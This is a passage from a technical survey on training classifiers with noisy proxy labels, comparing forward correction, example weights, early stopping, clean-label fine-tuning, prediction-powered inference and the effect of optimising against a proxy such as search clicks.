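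Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a single training example, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the model is certain of one class, namely the true class with the highest probability of producing that proxy label. Under symmetric noise, this is always the class that the proxy label names, so corrected and uncorrected networks memorise the same thing. Other noise can leave part of the correction in place. In the CIFAR-10 noise that swaps 60% of cat and dog labels, a "dog" label is more likely to come from a cat than from a dog. A network that fully minimised the corrected loss would still be right about 60% of the training cats and dogs, compared with 40% without correction. (Feng and colleagues exclude such noise by assuming that each class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other.)

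The theorem describes the training data better than it describes new cases. It assumes that every possible input appears in the training set with one label, and so predicts accuracy of at most about 50% when half the labels are wrong. Real networks do much better on test images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 89.1% for forward correction on CIFAR-10 at this noise level, after 200 epochs, in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*.

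Since memorisation stops the loss from averaging over similar cases, it helps to have several proxy labels for each case. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily towards that of an ideal method that discards every wrong label. Search engines often have several labels per case already. If a result appears 1,000 times and gets 500 clicks, its corrected loss is lowest at q = 0.8, even in a network that memorises it. Click rates are noisier for rare queries. After ten appearances, the standard error of the click rate is about 0.16, which becomes 0.32 on the scale of η.

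### Estimation error compared with memorisation

Zhang and colleagues also ran forward correction with the exact T, and their results can be used to compare the two explanations. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% to similar classes | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
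| Forward correction, 200 epochs | 89.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 54.7 | 24.9 |
| Stopped early | 90.0 | 72.0 | 88.0 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| With a floor on the loss | 90.4 | 71.7 | – | 55.8 | 27.4 |
| With Mixup, stopped early | 90.9 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 91.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Training to the end gave results between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points worse than stopping early. Feng and colleagues found a much larger decline, probably in part because their longest runs were four times as long.

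Zhang and colleagues then replaced the exact T with an estimate from the proxy labels. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction scored 66.7%, so estimating T lowered the score by 1.7 points, about half as much as training for too long did. When the wrong labels came from similar classes, it scored 85.5%, with estimation lowering the score by 2.0 points and late training by only 0.5. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and which problem is worse depends on the noise.

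The two problems can also make each other worse. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate T from a first network's probabilities. If that network has memorised its labels and become overconfident, the estimate exaggerates the errors, just as it would if they counted the network's predictions instead.

Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the corrected loss and adds a second use of T. For each training example, it calculates the probability of every true class given the features and the proxy label. In the search example, an unclicked result with q = 0.8 still has a 64% chance of being good. When the most likely class differs from the proxy label, the method pushes the model towards that class, more strongly when its lead is larger. The method ran for all 200 epochs and still beat the early-stopped version with Mixup in every column. A correction made during training can therefore last for a run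 of ordinary length if something besides the corrected loss counteracts the wrong labels.

### Example weights in a network that fits everything

Example weights have a similar weakness, since their effect can fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs while making one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of test images classified as dogs no longer had any clear relation to the weights. The same happened when they flipped 5% of the training labels.

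A model that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to trade one error against another, so it matters little which errors count more. Suppose that the nearest positive example lies at 1 on a line, the nearest negative one at −1, and the positive one has a weight of 100. Let the model's log-odds be s(x − b), where b is the decision boundary and s is the steepness. For confident correct predictions, cross-entropy falls exponentially as the log-odds move further in the right direction. With an exactly exponential loss, the best boundary for a given s is

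b = −log(100)/(2s).

The boundary's offset from the midpoint is −0.46 when s = 5 and −0.05 when s = 50. Training keeps raising s because each increase lowers the loss, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint, where it would be without weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect formally and extends the analysis to weights that the model learns during training.

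The finding applies directly to Natarajan and colleagues' method, which puts the corrected threshold into the loss as a class weight. In the search example, weighting each click by 1.86 shifts the log-odds by about 0.62, which makes little difference once a network's log-odds have reached 20.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for weights that change during training. Linear models and very wide networks trained with squared loss end up at almost the same solution as they would without weights, provided that each weight settles at a positive value. The weights learned by Ren and colleagues' method can be zero, so they may not meet this condition. An example whose weight stays at zero is effectively removed from the training set, and Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class had a lasting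 effect, unlike giving them less weight.

Learned weights have not protected well against memorisation in practice either. In the earlier CIFAR-100 comparison with symmetric noise, the network trained with them lost nearly half its accuracy between the best epoch and the last. A wrong label that gets a positive weight at enough training steps can still influence the network.

### Losses and regularisation that restore the weights

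Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the exponential shape of the loss. They propose losses that fall more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/m, where m is the log-odds in favour of the correct label. In the example on the line, the 1/m loss puts the best boundary at −0.82 for every value of s, so the weight of 100 keeps its effect however confident the model becomes.

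Experiments compared cross-entropy with a new loss designed to preserve the effect of weights. They used photographs of cats and dogs with ten times as many cats, and photographs of faces in which hair colour was unevenly distributed between men and women. The networks fitted all their training data. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but improved accuracy with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine points. These datasets had correct labels and a shift in the population, so the results show that weights can still have an effect when a network fits its training data perfectly, but not that fitting wrong labels is harmless. With proxy labels, the new loss would still reward the network for memorising the errors.

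L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can also restore some of the effect because it stops s from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it did, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same contrast for deep networks on CIFAR-10, but little difference on simple separable data after 10,000 epochs with either kind of regularisation. Zhai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the weights still have almost no effect unless regularisation is strong enough to noticeably reduce the fit to the training data.

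This makes the weights hard to interpret because, as Byrd and Lipton point out, their effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to them. A weight of 1.86 may be right in theory, but the developer still needs true labels to measure how much of its effect remains after training.

### Stopping early or limiting the loss

The most direct remedy is to stop training before the network memorises much. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) measured how much accuracy this could preserve on medical images with symmetric label noise. They trained for 70 epochs without correction and compared accuracy at the best epoch with accuracy at the last. On the eight datasets with more than two classes, average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.9% with 10% noise, and from 82.2% to 54.7% with 50% noise. They chose the best epoch by test accuracy, so a stopping rule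 used in practice would probably preserve somewhat less.

Choosing when to stop requires some evidence about the true labels, because a network can fit the proxy labels better while its accuracy on the true ones falls. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images to choose one stopping epoch at 60% noise on CIFAR-10, then applied it to every other setting. Stopping there helped in all five, so the choice need not be very precise.

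Developers may find it easier to stop training before the correction disappears than Byrd and Lipton's 1,000-epoch experiments suggest. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme importance weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs.

In *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, Toner and Storkey (2023) stop the training loss from falling too far. Suppose a task has two clearly distinct classes and 40% of labels flip at random. A model that knows the true classes but not which labels flipped has an average loss of 0.673, the entropy of a 60–40 split. Forward correction stops the loss from falling below 0.511, but a loss between 0.511 and 0.673 still indicates memorisation. Their method reverses the direction of training whenever the average loss on a batch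 drops below 0.673.

With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this floor raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2% and that of ordinary training from 59.9% to 76.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' table, stopping early helps about as much as a floor. To calculate the floor, the developer needs only the overall error rate, and can estimate it from a small clean set that also has proxy labels. But the formula assumes that every case clearly belongs to one class, so it suits photographs better than clicks, where users disagree.

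### Freezing the features

Another option is to train only a final layer on features from a network that has never seen the proxy labels, which leaves fewer parameters for memorising errors. Feng and colleagues did this with features learned without labels. Forward correction then worked as the theory predicts, improving accuracy, particularly at high noise levels, and improving calibration more consistently.

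Two other versions combine forward correction with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. One keeps the pretrained features frozen, and the other trains the whole pretrained network. The comparison also includes DivideMix, which separates examples that look clean from those that look mislabelled.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 50% | Clothing1M |
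|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 46.7 | 69.0 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 46.6 | 69.8 |
| Mixup alone | 95.6 | 87.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Forward, Mixup, frozen features | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 58.6 | 61.9 |
| Forward, Mixup, whole network | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 64.9 | 72.2 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 74.6 | 74.8 |

Frozen features helped most when 80% of the labels were noisy. On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, they did worse than no correction, presumably because the features did not suit the task and the network could not adapt them. Training the whole network worked better there, but Mixup alone provided most of that gain. Feng and colleagues call their results fully competitive with methods that select clean examples. That seems generous, since DivideMix was more accurate in every column here.

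Freezing part of a network may not prevent memorisation. Moturu and colleagues froze all of their pretrained network except the last block and the output layer, and it still lost an average of 27 points between its best and last epochs at 50% noise. Even a single trainable layer can overfit if it has many features and few examples, as Wang and Zhang found with their logistic regressions.

### Shifting the outputs of a network that has memorised

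A post-shift avoids part of the problem because the developer applies it after training, so further training cannot undo it. Whether it works depends on how the developer chooses its size. In the example on the line, a model with s = 50 and a boundary at 0 needs a log-odds shift of 41 to move the boundary to −0.82. A search over thresholds on the clean set can find that value. A formula that adds log(100), or 4.6, moves the boundary only to −0.09, so it fails for the same reason as the weights.

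Once memorisation has changed the order of cases, no threshold can restore it. For example, if half of the results with η = 0.8 get a click and 30% of those with η = 0.4 do, a model that has learned these click probabilities ranks every result in the first group above every result in the second. A model that has memorised a single click or non-click for each result instead scores the clicked results near 1 and the rest near 0. Given a random pair with one result from each group, it ranks them correctly 35% of the time, wrongly 15% of the time, and as tied the other 50%. The area under the ROC curve falls from 1 to 0.60. New cases are less affected because the network hasn't memorised labels for them, but its errors on similar training cases can still affect their scores.

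Correction weights also depend on accurate proxy probabilities, and Feng and colleagues prove that full memorisation makes a model's probabilities as overconfident as they can be. A post-shift therefore works best on a snapshot of the network saved before it memorised much. Saving several snapshots and searching for a threshold on each takes little computation, but using a small clean set to choose among many snapshots risks overfitting.

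There is little direct evidence on whether it is better to correct during training or afterwards. Correction weights did slightly better than forward correction in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hiranandani and colleagues, but one final score for each method does not show how either changes as memorisation proceeds. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on a different problem. The task was to predict an interval that contains the true number 90% of the time, when high values are more common in use than in the training data.

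Choi compared adjusting the finished model's predictions with adjusting its parameters, using simulated data and assuming that the size of the shift was known. Both methods achieved the intended 90% coverage, so the better method was the one with narrower intervals. With five features and 2,000 training examples, adjusting the predictions was better. With 50 features and only 50 examples, adjusting the parameters gave intervals up to 43% narrower, because the finished model's predictions were too uncertain to be a good basis for adjustment. Choi's models were linear and regularised, so they did not memorise wrong labels as a deep network can. Still, the result suggests that a later correction is not necessarily safer when data are scarce, since it inherits the weaknesses of the model it adjusts.

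## Whether clean labels are worth more for correcting or for training

A correction uses the clean set to adjust what a model has learned from the proxy. A developer can also use the true labels as ordinary training data, and with a pretrained model this can take surprisingly few of them. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for doing so. (This is not the team that proved the bounds on relative signal strength.) The paper studies weak supervision, in which the proxy labels come from cheap sources such as hand-written rules. For example, one rule labels a film review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented".

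The experiments used eight English datasets, each with between about 1,700 and 115,000 training examples. Four tasks were to classify texts, two were to classify the relation between two things named in a sentence, and two were to find names of people, places and organisations. On the six classification datasets, the rules' combined vote matched the true label for 55% to 81% of test examples. Every method started from RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained on about 100 billion words.

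Some of the methods compared, including learned example weights and label correction, need a clean set to train. The others trained only on the rules' labels, but used a clean validation set to choose their settings and decide when to stop. When the researchers gave these methods a validation set labelled by the rules instead, they barely did better than the rules themselves, and randomly chosen settings worked just as well. The published results therefore depended on the clean labels. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on the clean validation sets alone, which beat all the specialised methods in all but one case.

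Those validation sets contained up to 12,000 examples, so they repeated the comparison with smaller ones. The main competing method was COSINE, which retrains a model on its own predictions and was one of the best methods available. COSINE did better with fewer than five clean examples per class, but with ten per class, training on the clean examples did better on three of the four text classification datasets. On the fourth, a news dataset, one form of fine-tuning was still about a point behind COSINE at 20 per class, but another was ahead. On the relation datasets, training on the clean examples needed 10 to 20 per class to do better. For finding names, it needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400, or 0.3% of the proxy data, on the other.

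Training only on clean labels leaves the proxy labels unused, so Zhu, Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the proxy labels first and then on the clean ones. With as few as five clean examples per class, this simple baseline did about as well as COSINE or learned weights followed by the same second stage, and it needed much less computation. In most cases it also beat mixing the two kinds of label in a single training run. But the benefit of the proxy labels shrank quickly as clean labels were added. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences), training on the proxy labels first added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

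These results weaken the case for complicated training methods, but they are little evidence for or against thresholds or correction weights, which the researchers did not test. Hiranandani and colleagues compared correction weights with fine-tuning, and the weights did better on the census and face data. The results also depend on pretraining. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained only on 100 clean images per class reached only 39% accuracy, whereas RoBERTa had learned a great deal about English in pretraining before it saw its first ten examples. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 or 10 million words learned the rules' mistakes sooner, and the smallest struggled to do better than the rules at any point in training.

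### Harder tasks and labels from language models

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the benchmark was too easy. They reproduced the finding on six of the old datasets. On four of them, training on clean labels alone matched the best use of the proxy with fewer than 200 labels in total. They then assembled harder tasks, with more classes, rarer classes or a need for expert knowledge. The table compares training on clean labels alone with training on the proxy first. The scores are accuracies, except for the contract clauses, which are scored by the F-measure averaged over the classes.

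| Task | Clean labels | Clean only | Proxy, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations, 10 classes | 100 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| | 401 | 0.684 | 0.726 |
| | 1,607 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 18 classes | 127 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| | 508 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| | 2,033 | 0.898 | 0.899 |
| Unfair contract clauses, 9 classes | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

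The proxy helps most on the contract data. More than 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 random labels include fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. A law student's rules could find examples of those classes that a small random sample would mostly miss.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. On a dataset of banking queries, clean labels alone needed more than 1,000 examples to catch up, but the dataset has 77 classes, so that is only about 13 examples per class. The point where clean labels catch up is also hard to locate when the two approaches perform similarly. On the chemical data, better rules moved it from about 800 labels to about 1,600, but by then the two scores differed by less than a point. Zhu, Shen and colleagues also point out that writing rules takes time that experts could have spent labelling examples. This objection does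 not apply to a search engine's clicks, which take no extra effort to collect.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed budget when the proxy labels come from a language model. A small model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, supplied the weak labels, and a larger one, Llama-3 with eight billion, trained first on those and then on true labels. They assumed that a true label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. Averaged over three yes-or-no tasks, the best mixtures were:

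| Budget | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are weak | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels contains about 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones, which splits the money roughly in half. With $1,025, weak labels account for only about 4% of the spending. But the price of $0.10 per weak label understates their cost, because the small model had been trained on 8,000 true labels for each task.

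Larger models needed fewer true labels. On exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after fine-tuning on about ten correct examples, and weak labels that were 70% accurate added nothing. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably need even fewer examples on similar tasks. But a capable model can already answer many exam questions, so the examples mainly have to show it what the developer wants. It won't have learned what the users of a particular search engine find satisfying, so a few ratings may be less useful there than these results suggest.

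### How much a small clean set can measure

The argument for using clean labels to correct a model is that a threshold is one number, while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base can change more than 100 million. In classical statistics, fitting k numbers to n cases raises the expected cross-entropy on new cases by about k/2n above the best that those numbers allow. With 500 clean labels, this excess is 0.001 for one threshold-like number and 0.02 for 20 correction weights. RoBERTa-base describes each text with 768 features, so even a new output layer for two classes has 769 numbers, and the formula would give an excess of 0.77. That is more than the total cross-entropy of guessing 50/50 (0.69). The formula no longer applies at that point, but classical theory gives little reason to expect such a model to work.

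Yet fine-tuning does work, in some cases with 20 examples. Zhu, Shen and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps, though the loss had usually settled within 300, and found that fitting the clean examples so closely did no harm. Pretraining arranges the features so that many simple rules for separating the examples also work on new cases. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many labels fine-tuning needs, though it is more useful for models without such features and for correction weights, which overfitted a clean set of 100 faces.

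Small clean sets are weakest at measuring accuracy, which a developer has to do to compare the two approaches. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n random cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 100, this is 4 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily be anything from 72% to 88%. Choosing the best of several candidates also biases the winner's score upward, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck on those cases. The last two columns of the table show the winner's average score when every candidate has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are unrelated.

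| Clean cases | Standard error | Best of 10 candidates | Best of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 86% | 89% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 83% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 82% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 81% | 81% |

Choosing the best threshold inflates the score less than this, because neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same decisions. Suppose that 25 of 100 clean cases are toss-ups, where either decision is equally likely to be right. Each time the threshold passes one of them, the number of correct decisions rises or falls by one at random. A random walk of 25 steps peaks on average about 3.5 above its start, so the best threshold would score about 83.5% even if the model's true accuracy were 80% at all of those thresholds. With 1,000 cases, 250 of them toss-ups, it would score about 81.2%.

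The inflation does little harm to the chosen threshold, since the candidates are equally good, but it distorts the decision about whether to use a correction at all. A correction with many settings to choose from will seem to beat a simpler one even if it adds nothing. Scoring the winner on clean cases that were not used to choose it avoids this problem. But if a developer holds out 200 of 500 labels for this, the measured difference in accuracy between two models that disagree on 10% of cases has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the clean set in turn as the test set, makes better use of the labels but requires several training runs.

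### Features from the proxy and an adjustment from the clean set

A middle course is to learn the features from the proxy and use the clean labels only to decide how to combine them. Suppose a network trained on clicks has learned to measure how well a page matches the query, r, and how sensational its title is, s. Suppose also that

log-odds of a click = 2r + 2s − 2,

log-odds of a good rating = 3r − s − 1.

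A page with r = 1 and s = 0 has the same click probability, 0.5, as a page with r = 0 and s = 1. No threshold on the click probability can separate them, although 88% of users would rate the first page as good and only 12% the second. A logistic regression on r and s has only three numbers to fit, and it can learn the second formula from a few hundred ratings. The network has already used the clicks to learn the harder task of recognising matching pages and sensational titles.

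This works only if training on the proxy led the network to learn the features that the true label depends on. Users click before they have read a page, so a network trained on clicks may learn little about whether the page is accurate. Fine-tuning the whole network can add missing features, but the network then has to learn them from the clean labels alone.

### When proxy preferences reduce the need for expert data

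The same idea has a formal version for language models that learn from preferences, where a rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Expert raters are expensive, so developers often rely on cheaper ones. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give conditions under which plentiful proxy preferences provably reduce the number of expert preferences needed. They compare two ideal models, one that follows the proxy raters' preferences perfectly and one that follows the experts'. Each gives every prompt a distribution over possible answers. The conditions are:

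1. **Same groups.** The expert model treats two prompts identically exactly when the proxy model does.
2. **Same range.** Every distribution of answers that the expert model uses is one that the proxy model gives to some prompt, though perhaps the wrong one.
3. **Few dimensions.** A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe all of these distributions.
4. **No sudden jumps.** If the proxy model treats two prompts nearly alike, so does the expert model.

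The 2024 preprint of the paper illustrates these conditions with a student doctor and an experienced one. Two patients, both students in their twenties, complain of morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and suggests painkillers, while the experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. The student doctor is wrong about both patients, but groups them together, as the experienced doctor does, and knows what a blood test is. The experienced doctor's cases then only have to show which advice belongs to which group. Crowd workers without medical training would probably not meet the conditions. If they treat morning headaches like any other headache, their preferences merge two groups that need different advice, and nothing learned from those preferences can distinguish the groups.

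When the conditions hold, the expert model is the proxy model with a small adapter inserted in the middle. The developer trains the whole model on proxy preferences, freezes it, and then trains only the adapter on expert preferences. The number of expert preferences sufficient to guarantee an error of ε then grows roughly like (c/ε)^D instead of (c′/ε)^D′, where c and c′ are constants and D′, the number of dimensions needed to describe the prompts themselves, is much larger than D. If the quantity in brackets were 10 in both cases, going from 20 dimensions to 3 would cut the sufficient number of examples from 10²⁰ to 1,000. Learning without the proxy may need fewer than 10²⁰ examples, however, because that number is only known to be enough. The analysis also assumes that the first stage recovers the proxy model's components exactly.

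A conference poster for the paper gives a mathematical example that meets the conditions. The proxy model divides the expert model's log-probabilities for three possible answers by five, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Expert probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. This is a very easy case, since the proxy preserves the order of the answers and a single number can undo the distortion.

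In the earlier click examples, opposite errors in two groups of results can give good and bad pages the same click probability, which breaks the first condition. A single pair of flip rates narrows the range of click probabilities, which breaks the second condition, but that proxy needs only a new threshold. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a proxy that fails them can still be useful. To find out whether they hold, a developer has to judge from what the raters know or compare the two kinds of rater on the same prompts.

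### Editing the weights directly

Researchers can also use clean examples to edit a trained network's weights directly. In *Verifix*, Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024) run a small set of clean examples through the network and record each layer's activity. They find the directions in which this activity varies most, then change the weights in a single step so that each layer responds less to activity in other directions. The idea is that memorised errors depend on unusual patterns of activity that correctly labelled examples seldom produce.

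Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) tested a later version, *SAP*, on image datasets with 10% or 25% of the labels corrupted. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 87.7%, while fine-tuning on 5,000 clean images reached 86.2%. On Clothing1M, the gain was about two points. Using more than 1,000 trusted examples brought no significant further improvement.

The method is a poor fit for most proxies. After choosing the trusted examples, it updates the network using only their inputs, so it can suppress memorised noise but can't train the network to predict the true label where that differs from the proxy. The experiments also trusted the 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss, rather than examples verified by people. These are the examples whose proxy labels the network predicts best, and in the census data they could include many unmarried men with the wrong label.

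### What spoils a clean set

Sets of true labels often contain errors. Kodge and colleagues note that expert relabelling is itself prone to error, and researchers have found wrong labels even in widely used benchmarks. Random errors do limited damage. If 5% of the clean labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77% and one with 90% scores 86%, so the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 9.

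One-sided rating errors bias the correction. Suppose raters rate one in five good results as bad. The share of good ratings then reaches 50% only where 62.5% of users would be satisfied, and with the usual click rates, a search for the best threshold settles near 0.41 instead of 0.35.

Errors that match the proxy label are worse, because they can reverse a comparison. Suppose a corrected and an uncorrected model disagree on 10 of every 100 cases, and the uncorrected model agrees with the proxy on all 10. The corrected model is right on six of them and the uncorrected model on four, so the correction gains two points. If raters can see the proxy label and wrongly accept it in a third of the cases where it is mistaken, the corrected model appears right on four and the uncorrected model on six, so the correction seems to lose two points. Raters should therefore not see the proxy label when labeling.

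The labels in a clean set can also be correct but come from an unrepresentative sample. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, half of the ratings are good only where two-thirds of all users are satisfied, which moves the threshold on click probability from 0.35 to 0.43. A developer who knows this ratio can correct for it by counting each good rating twice. Otherwise, it is better to ask for ratings of randomly chosen results, though this costs more than waiting for volunteers.

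A random sample is not necessarily the best one for training. Zhu, Shen and colleagues varied how many of the clean labels agreed with the proxy while keeping the total fixed. The second stage of training worked best when about half agreed, and much less well when more than 70% did. An example whose two labels agree gives the model no information about where the proxy is wrong, and may reinforce what the model has already learned from the proxy. If a proxy is right 80% of the time, most of a random clean set will be such examples. Mallen and Belrose chose the examples the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

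A sample chosen in either way is unsuitable for setting a threshold or measuring accuracy. A model is much less accurate on its hardest cases than on ordinary ones, and a set in which half the labels contradict the proxy makes the proxy look far less accurate than it is. A developer who wants to use clean labels for both training and measurement should first set aside a random sample for measurement, then choose the training cases from the rest.

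### Combining both kinds of label to estimate a quantity

Sometimes the aim is an estimate instead of a classifier. The operator of a search engine may want to know what share of its results users would rate as good, without needing to decide about any particular result. The average of a few hundred ratings gives an unbiased but imprecise answer. The average of a million model predictions gives a precise one that may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines them:

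estimate = average prediction on the unlabelled cases + average of (true label − prediction) on the clean cases.

The second term measures the predictions' average error and removes it. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of a million results are good. On 500 results that users have rated, it predicts 31%, but users rated only 25% as good. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 24%. The predictions can come from any model, however bad, as long as it was not trained on the rated results and both samples come from the same population.

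The standard error is √(V₁/n + V₂/N), where V₁ is the variance of the prediction errors on the n clean cases and V₂ is the variance of the predictions on the N unlabelled ones. When N is very large, the second term is negligible, and the method is more precise than the plain average of the ratings whenever the errors vary less than the ratings do.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on data with known answers. The table shows how many true labels each approach needed to establish a finding, such as that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms.

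| Question | With predictions | True labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure and chemical modification | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |
| Typical level of gene expression | 764 | 900 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |

The savings ranged from 15% to 60%. Treating the predictions as true labels gave intervals that missed the right answer in every application.

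A weak proxy can cancel the benefit. Suppose the operator uses clicks as the predictions. In the earlier example with 20% of results good, clicks and ratings disagree on 160 of every 1,000 results, half in each direction. The difference between rating and click then has a variance of 0.16, the same as the ratings alone, so the clicks add nothing. The operator can fix this by relying on the predictions only in part, multiplying them by a number λ in both terms of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluations by people, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. With λ = 0.5, the variance in the click example falls to 0.12, so the operator needs a quarter fewer ratings. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) chooses λ automatically.

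That saving agrees with the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the number of true labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the true label that the predictions explain. The correlation between clicks and ratings in the example is 0.5, so R² is 0.25. Large savings require quite a good proxy. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the labels, and a correlation of about 0.9 saves 80%.

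More precise estimates could also help with correction. The simplest correction weights divide each class's true share by its share among the proxy labels, and prediction-powered inference can estimate the true share from fewer ratings. But it can't identify which results are good or remove the bias of a clean set that represents the wrong population.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the clean labels to train a model that fills in the missing labels, then uses them again to remove the bias in the model's predictions. This largely avoids the choice between training and correcting that seems to follow from requiring that the model has not seen the clean cases. The method gave more precise estimates than setting aside a fixed part of the clean set for training, and its intervals usually varied less.

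## Whether a repair survives optimisation against the proxy

Goodhart's law casts doubt on every repair that relies on an existing set of true labels. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. In machine learning, the law matters when a system maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the outcome its designers want.

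Errors in proxy labels do less harm when a model only classifies the cases it is given than when it selects cases for their high proxy scores. At the click rates given earlier, users click even a perfect search result with a probability of only 0.6. Suppose that 1% of pages are bait, which 95% of users click and nobody rates as good. A classifier that judges every page will wrongly accept the bait, which adds at most one percentage point to its error rate. But an engine that shows the most clickable of 100 candidate pages will show bait whenever the candidates include any, which happens for 63% of queries. The labels are the same in both cases, but the engine selects the pages with the highest scores, and those are the pages where clicks are most misleading.

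### Choosing the best of many candidates

The candidate with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, even when nobody is trying to mislead the scorer. Suppose candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. The scores then have a variance of 2, and the highest of 100 scores is about 3.5 on average. Since half the variance in the scores comes from the error, a candidate's expected true value is half its score, so the winner's true value is about 1.8 on average.

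| Number of candidates | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the pick | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| True value of the pick | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Highest true value among the candidates | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Here, selecting from more candidates raises the value of the pick, but by less than it raises the score.

A developer with a clean set would discover that the scores are twice as high as they should be and could halve them all. The forecast for the winner would then be right, but the same candidate would still win. A new threshold or a rising calibration curve would also leave the winner unchanged, since neither changes the order of the scores.

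A correction that varies with the case can change which candidate is chosen. If the error variance is v, a score of s has an expected true value of s/(1 + v). A score of 3 from a source with an error variance of 4 therefore has an expected true value of 0.6, while a score of 2 from a source with an error variance of 0.25 has one of 1.6. If each source supplies 50 of the 100 candidates, choosing the highest raw score nearly always picks one from the unreliable source, with an average true value of about 1.0. Choosing the highest corrected score raises that average to about 2.0.

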